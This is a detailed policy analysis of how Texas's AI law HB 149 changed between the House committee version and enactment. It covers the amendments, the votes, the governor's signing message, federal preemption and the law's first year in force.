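According to The Texas Tribune, the money would pay for 20 new staff, 12 of them in the attorney general's office. The others would most likely work at the Department of Information Resources, which would run the sandbox. Over two years, $25 million comes to more than $600,000 per person per year, so most of it must be for something other than salaries, such as computer systems or contractors.

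Texas Policy Research treats the cost as a reason to oppose the bill, and $25 million is a lot to spend on enforcing bans that most companies will never risk breaking. But the protection against private lawsuits that other free-market groups wanted makes the attorney general's share hard to avoid. If private citizens can't sue under the AI rules, state employees have to read the complaints, investigate them and bring the cases. If the legislature passed the bans without paying for those 12 positions, there would be almost nobody to enforce them. The sandbox is easier to cut, because the bans would work just as well without it.

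## From the House floor to a law in force

The House amended CSHB 149 on April 22, the day for which the HRO prepared its report, and removed the rules on political speech. It amended the bill again on April 23. A Senate committee then replaced the text, the full Senate amended it three times, and the House accepted the result on May 30. The final bill kept the fines, the cure period and the intent requirement for discrimination.

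### The House amendments

Capriglione's first amendment removed the whole section on political viewpoint discrimination, which would have barred anyone, with listed exceptions, from using AI on an online platform to block, demonetize or "de-boost" a person. The Texas Legislature's text of the amendment replaces that section with a single sentence banning AI systems developed or deployed with the "sole intent" of impairing someone's rights under the US Constitution. The House adopted the amendment 147 to 0, according to the Texas House's *House Journal* (2025).

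The new sentence places almost no limits on social media companies. The Constitution's guarantee of free speech restricts governments, so a private platform doesn't normally violate anyone's constitutional rights by deleting a post, even for political reasons. A government agency could violate the new rule, but only if its sole aim was to violate those rights, and an agency can nearly always point to another aim, such as catching criminals.

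The amendment dealt with two complaints from the bill's free-market critics. NetChoice had listed the viewpoint rules among the bill's "fatal flaws", and Czerniawski had objected that the filed bill expanded discrimination law by treating political viewpoint as a protected class. The amendment also made any description of the viewpoint rules in the HRO's analysis out of date by that evening.

The House then advanced the bill 137 to 10. Nine of the ten opponents were Republicans. The journal does not record the opponents' reasons, but on the same day seven of them also opposed HB 26, on nutrition services in Medicaid, and six opposed a bill to have Medicaid cover lactation consultations. Those members' votes on HB 149 may have had more to do with the size of government than with AI.

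Capriglione offered another amendment on April 23, which the House adopted 147 to 0, according to LegiScan's *TX HB149* (2025). It almost certainly rewrote the section on sexual content, since the Texas Legislature's text of the House-passed bill differs there from the previous day's version. The new section bans intentionally developing or distributing an AI system "capable of" sexual text conversations while imitating a child. It also drops the instruction that courts consider marketing materials and terms of use when deciding whether a developer's sole intent was to produce unlawful sexual images.

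That deletion made the bill vaguer. NetChoice had complained that the bill's definition of intent was unclear, and the House removed the bill's only guidance on how to prove intent. A court can still consider an advertisement as ordinary evidence, but the instruction to do so is no longer in the law.

The House passed the bill the same day, 146 to 3. Some of the previous day's opponents may not have wanted to vote against a bill that had just gained a ban on sexual chatbots posing as children, but that is a guess.

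### The Senate committee's version

Senator Charles Schwertner, a Republican from Georgetown, sponsored the bill in the Senate. According to the Texas Tribune, he told a committee hearing that it would create guardrails that allow innovation while protecting people from harm. EFF-Austin's president also expressed support at this stage. The Tribune's article makes the bill sound stricter than it was. It describes a ban on AI "designed to manipulate human behavior", but the text covers only systems that intentionally encourage self-harm, violence or crime. An app designed to keep people gambling longer than they intended would be legal under this rule.

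The Senate's Business and Commerce Committee took testimony on May 1 and approved a substitute on May 20 by 11 votes to 0. The Texas Legislature's *Committee Substitute for H.B. No. 149* (2025) records that the committee reported the bill "adversely, with favorable Committee Substitute", which means that the committee preferred its own text to the House's, not that it rejected the bill.

The largest changes were to biometric privacy. The Senate committee amended the rule on online pictures and consent that TCJL had summarized in April, adding an exception for images that people post of themselves. The rule still protects you if a friend uploads a photo of you, but not if you upload it yourself.

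The committee also added an exception to the state's biometric privacy law for AI systems used to prevent or detect fraud, harassment, security incidents or "any other illegal activity." The Senate's version appears to exempt, for example, a face recognition system that a shop uses to spot people previously caught stealing there. CSHB 149 would have left that system under the privacy law because its purpose is to identify particular people. Supporters in April had presented the bill as a protection against privacy violations, but on this point the final law protects Texans less than the version the House debated.

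Insurers kept the exemption from the discrimination ban that they already had in CSHB 149. They are exempt because they are subject to insurance discrimination rules, whether or not they have obeyed them. The substitute added a conditional protection for federally insured banks, treating them as complying with the ban if they comply with all federal and state banking laws. A bank that used AI to deny loans to women on purpose would presumably break federal lending law and lose this protection, so the clause helps banks less than it first seems to.

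The Senate's substitute may give private businesses one new duty. CSHB 149 required government agencies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. For health care, agencies could do this in the forms patients sign. The Senate's text says that when AI is used in relation to a health care service or treatment, "the provider" must make the disclosure by the date of the first service, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. The text doesn't limit this to public hospitals. A private doctor could argue that it only applies the government's duty to health care, because the sentence refers back to that duty, but a cautious doctor will tell patients anyway. This is the one place where the Senate clearly moved toward critics who wanted more openness, though patients learn only that AI is involved, not what it concluded.

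The committee also narrowed the House's new ban on sexual chatbots. It now covers a system that "engages in" sexual conversations while imitating a child, instead of one "capable of" them. The House's wording could have covered a general chatbot whose developer had worked to prevent such conversations. HB 1709's ban on systems capable of producing unlawful images had the same problem.

### Schwertner's floor amendments

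Schwertner brought the substitute to the Senate floor on May 23, withdrew it, and brought it back after senators had dealt with two other bills. The Texas Senate's *Senate Journal* (2025) records no reason for the delay. The Senate then adopted three of his amendments without objection and passed the bill 31 to 0.

One amendment clarifies that the section on constitutional rights doesn't create or expand any right. This was mostly a precaution, because the section does so little.

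The law defines "governmental entity" to include state agencies and local governments but not hospital districts or public universities. The bans on social scoring and on identifying people by biometric data apply only to governmental entities, so they cover city police but not a university's police department. The disclosure rule uses a different term, "governmental agency", which the law doesn't define, so it is uncertain whether a state university has to tell applicants that they are talking to a chatbot.

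The third amendment could matter most in practice. A state agency doesn't have to carry out a duty in the act during a fiscal year unless the legislature has specifically appropriated money for it. An agency that skips a duty for lack of funding has to certify this in its next budget request and estimate what the duty would cost. In April, people arguing about the bill's cost assumed the state would have to pay for all of its programs. After this amendment, the legislature could pass the law and leave parts of it inactive by not funding them.

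The amendment could indirectly weaken enforcement. The attorney general can't use the act to demand information from a company until someone complains through a page on his website, and creating that page is one of the duties the amendment makes conditional on funding. Without the page, he could still notify a company of a violation and sue, but he would need to find evidence some other way.

### The House's second vote

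The House accepted the Senate's changes on May 30 by 121 votes to 17, with 2 members present but not voting. In less than six weeks, the number of opponents had fallen from 10 to 3 and then risen to 17.

Opposition grew less than the drop in support suggests. The yes votes fell by 25 between April 23 and May 30, but LegiScan lists ten members as absent for the later vote and none for the earlier one. Votes against the bill rose by 14, and no recorded explanation for the increase turned up. The Senate's changes could have put off members who wanted stricter rules as well as those who wanted looser ones, since they widened the biometric exemptions and added a disclosure duty in health care. Some members may also have voted no in May for the same reasons they had on April 22.

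### How the final law differs from CSHB 149

The Texas Legislature's enrolled text, the final version sent to the governor, differs from the Texas Legislature's text of CSHB 149 in these ways:

| | CSHB 149 | Enrolled law |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | Machine learning and related technology that trains statistical models | Any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs |
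| Political speech | Detailed ban on viewpoint discrimination | Ban on systems whose sole intent is to impair constitutional rights |
| Pictures online | Not consent to biometric capture | Not consent, unless the person made the picture public |
| AI for security or against crime | Biometric privacy law applies if the system identifies people | Exempt from that law |
| Health care disclosure | By agencies, allowed in patient forms | By the provider, by the first service except in emergencies |
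| Public universities and hospital districts | Not excluded from the bans on government uses | Excluded |
| Banks | No special rule | In compliance with the discrimination ban if they obey banking laws |
| Sexual chatbots imitating children | No specific ban | Banned |
| Evidence of sole intent for sexual images | Court must consider marketing or terms of use | No instruction |
| Attorney general's demands | Descriptions of a system's purpose, inputs, outputs and safeguards | "High-level" descriptions of the same things |
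| After a company cures a violation | Must notify the AI council and, if feasible, the person who complained | No need to notify either |
| Entry to the sandbox | Approval from the Department of Information Resources | Approval from the department and any agency that would normally regulate the company |

The new definition of AI probably broadens the law, because a system no longer has to use trained statistical models. Most of the other changes favor the companies and agencies that the law regulates. A person who files a complaint may never learn that the company admitted a problem and fixed it.

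The sandbox change works against companies. The sandbox, which the Texas Public Policy Foundation had praised in April, appeals to them mainly because it lets them test a product without a license, but now the licensing agency has to agree. An agency that thinks its license protects the public has a reason to refuse.

The law keeps CSHB 149's penalties, up to $200,000 for a violation that can't be cured, and its 60-day cure period. To avoid a lawsuit, a company must cure the violation in that time and send the attorney general a statement, with supporting documents, that it has done so and has changed its policies to prevent another. A licensing agency can add a penalty of up to $100,000 if a court has found a violation and the attorney general recommends it.

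Under the final law, as under CSHB 149, a disparate impact isn't enough by itself to prove intent to discriminate, and the law still doesn't define intent. The employer whose résumé tool rejects more women than men is in the same position as before, so the objection that the bill ignored accidental harm applies in full to the final law.

A company whose companion chatbot encourages self-harm may be even harder to hold liable than the missing definition suggests. Legislators left in place a defense under which a defendant isn't liable if it "discovers a violation" through feedback from someone who believes a violation has occurred. The defense doesn't require the defendant to act on what it discovers. If the attorney general persuaded a court that the company came to intend the harm when it kept the chatbot running after users complained, the company could reply that it discovered the violation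 through those complaints. The wording supports the company, though a court might well refuse to read the defense so literally, since that reading would reward companies for ignoring warnings.

Texas Policy Research, which thought the bill went too far, had proposed exemptions for small businesses and open-source developers and an expiration date. The final law includes none of these. It does add an agency's use and oversight of AI to what the state considers when it reviews whether that agency should continue to exist, but this review doesn't put the act itself up for renewal.

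### The governor's message and federal preemption

Governor Greg Abbott signed HB 149 on June 22, 2025, while Congress was considering a budget bill that could have stopped Texas from enforcing it. In a message from his office, he explained that the draft bill would prohibit states and local governments from enforcing AI laws for ten years, and that states that ignored the ban could lose a large amount of federal money. He wrote that he was signing HB 149 because it was "unclear what federal law may ultimately say". He couldn't wait for Congress to decide because June 22 was his last day to veto bills from the session.

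Abbott added that he would give executive agencies an instruction if federal law ended up prohibiting state enforcement. It would matter most for the Department of Information Resources, which runs the sandbox. The governor has less control over the attorney general, the act's main enforcer, because Texas voters elect that official separately.

The US Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025, to remove the moratorium from the budget bill, and President Trump signed the bill without it on July 4. In December 2025 he issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so HB 149 took effect on January 1, 2026, as planned. As of December 2026, no record was found of the task force suing Texas over the act or of Congress overriding it.

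HB 149 would be a poor target for such a lawsuit because it requires so little of companies that behave lawfully. The argument for a national rule rests on the combined burden of many state laws, which has been growing. In a 2026 look back at the HB 149 debate, Texas Policy Research cites a national report that counted more than 600 state AI bills in 2024, more than 1,200 in 2025 and another 1,200 pending early in 2026. Most such bills never pass, so these counts overstate what companies have to follow, but they are better evidence for the April critics' worry about a patchwork than anything in HB 149.

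The possibility of federal preemption also limits the "regulatory certainty" that the Texas Public Policy Foundation saw in the bill. HB 149 gives companies one set of AI rules across Texas by stopping cities such as Houston and Dallas from writing their own, but Congress could preempt those rules.

### The first year in force

The law gave the attorney general until September 1, 2026, eight months after it took effect, to put the complaint page online. Whether he met the deadline is unconfirmed.

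A search found no record of a complaint, a demand for information or a lawsuit under the act by December 2026. This is weak evidence that nothing happened, because an investigation can proceed without a public filing, and a company that cures a violation within 60 days never faces a lawsuit. The act could therefore be changing some companies' behavior without producing a court case. It is also too early to tell whether enforcement will be heavy-handed, as the free-market critics expected, or almost absent, as the other critics expected.

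No record turned up of sandbox rules or participants either. The department must create an application form by rule before companies can apply, and participants then report quarterly on their system's performance and risks. The department's annual report to the legislature must include the number of participants, which will be the simplest measure of companies' interest in the sandbox.

The same is true of appointments to the Artificial Intelligence Council. The governor names three of its seven members, the lieutenant governor and the speaker name two each, and the governor picks the chair from all seven. All must be Texas residents with expertise in a relevant field, which the law defines loosely enough to include "public policy and regulation". The council is only advisory, so the appointments matter little to the expansion of state power that Texas Policy Research feared.

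The agencies' next budget requests should show whether the sandbox and the complaint page are late or whether the legislature never paid for them.
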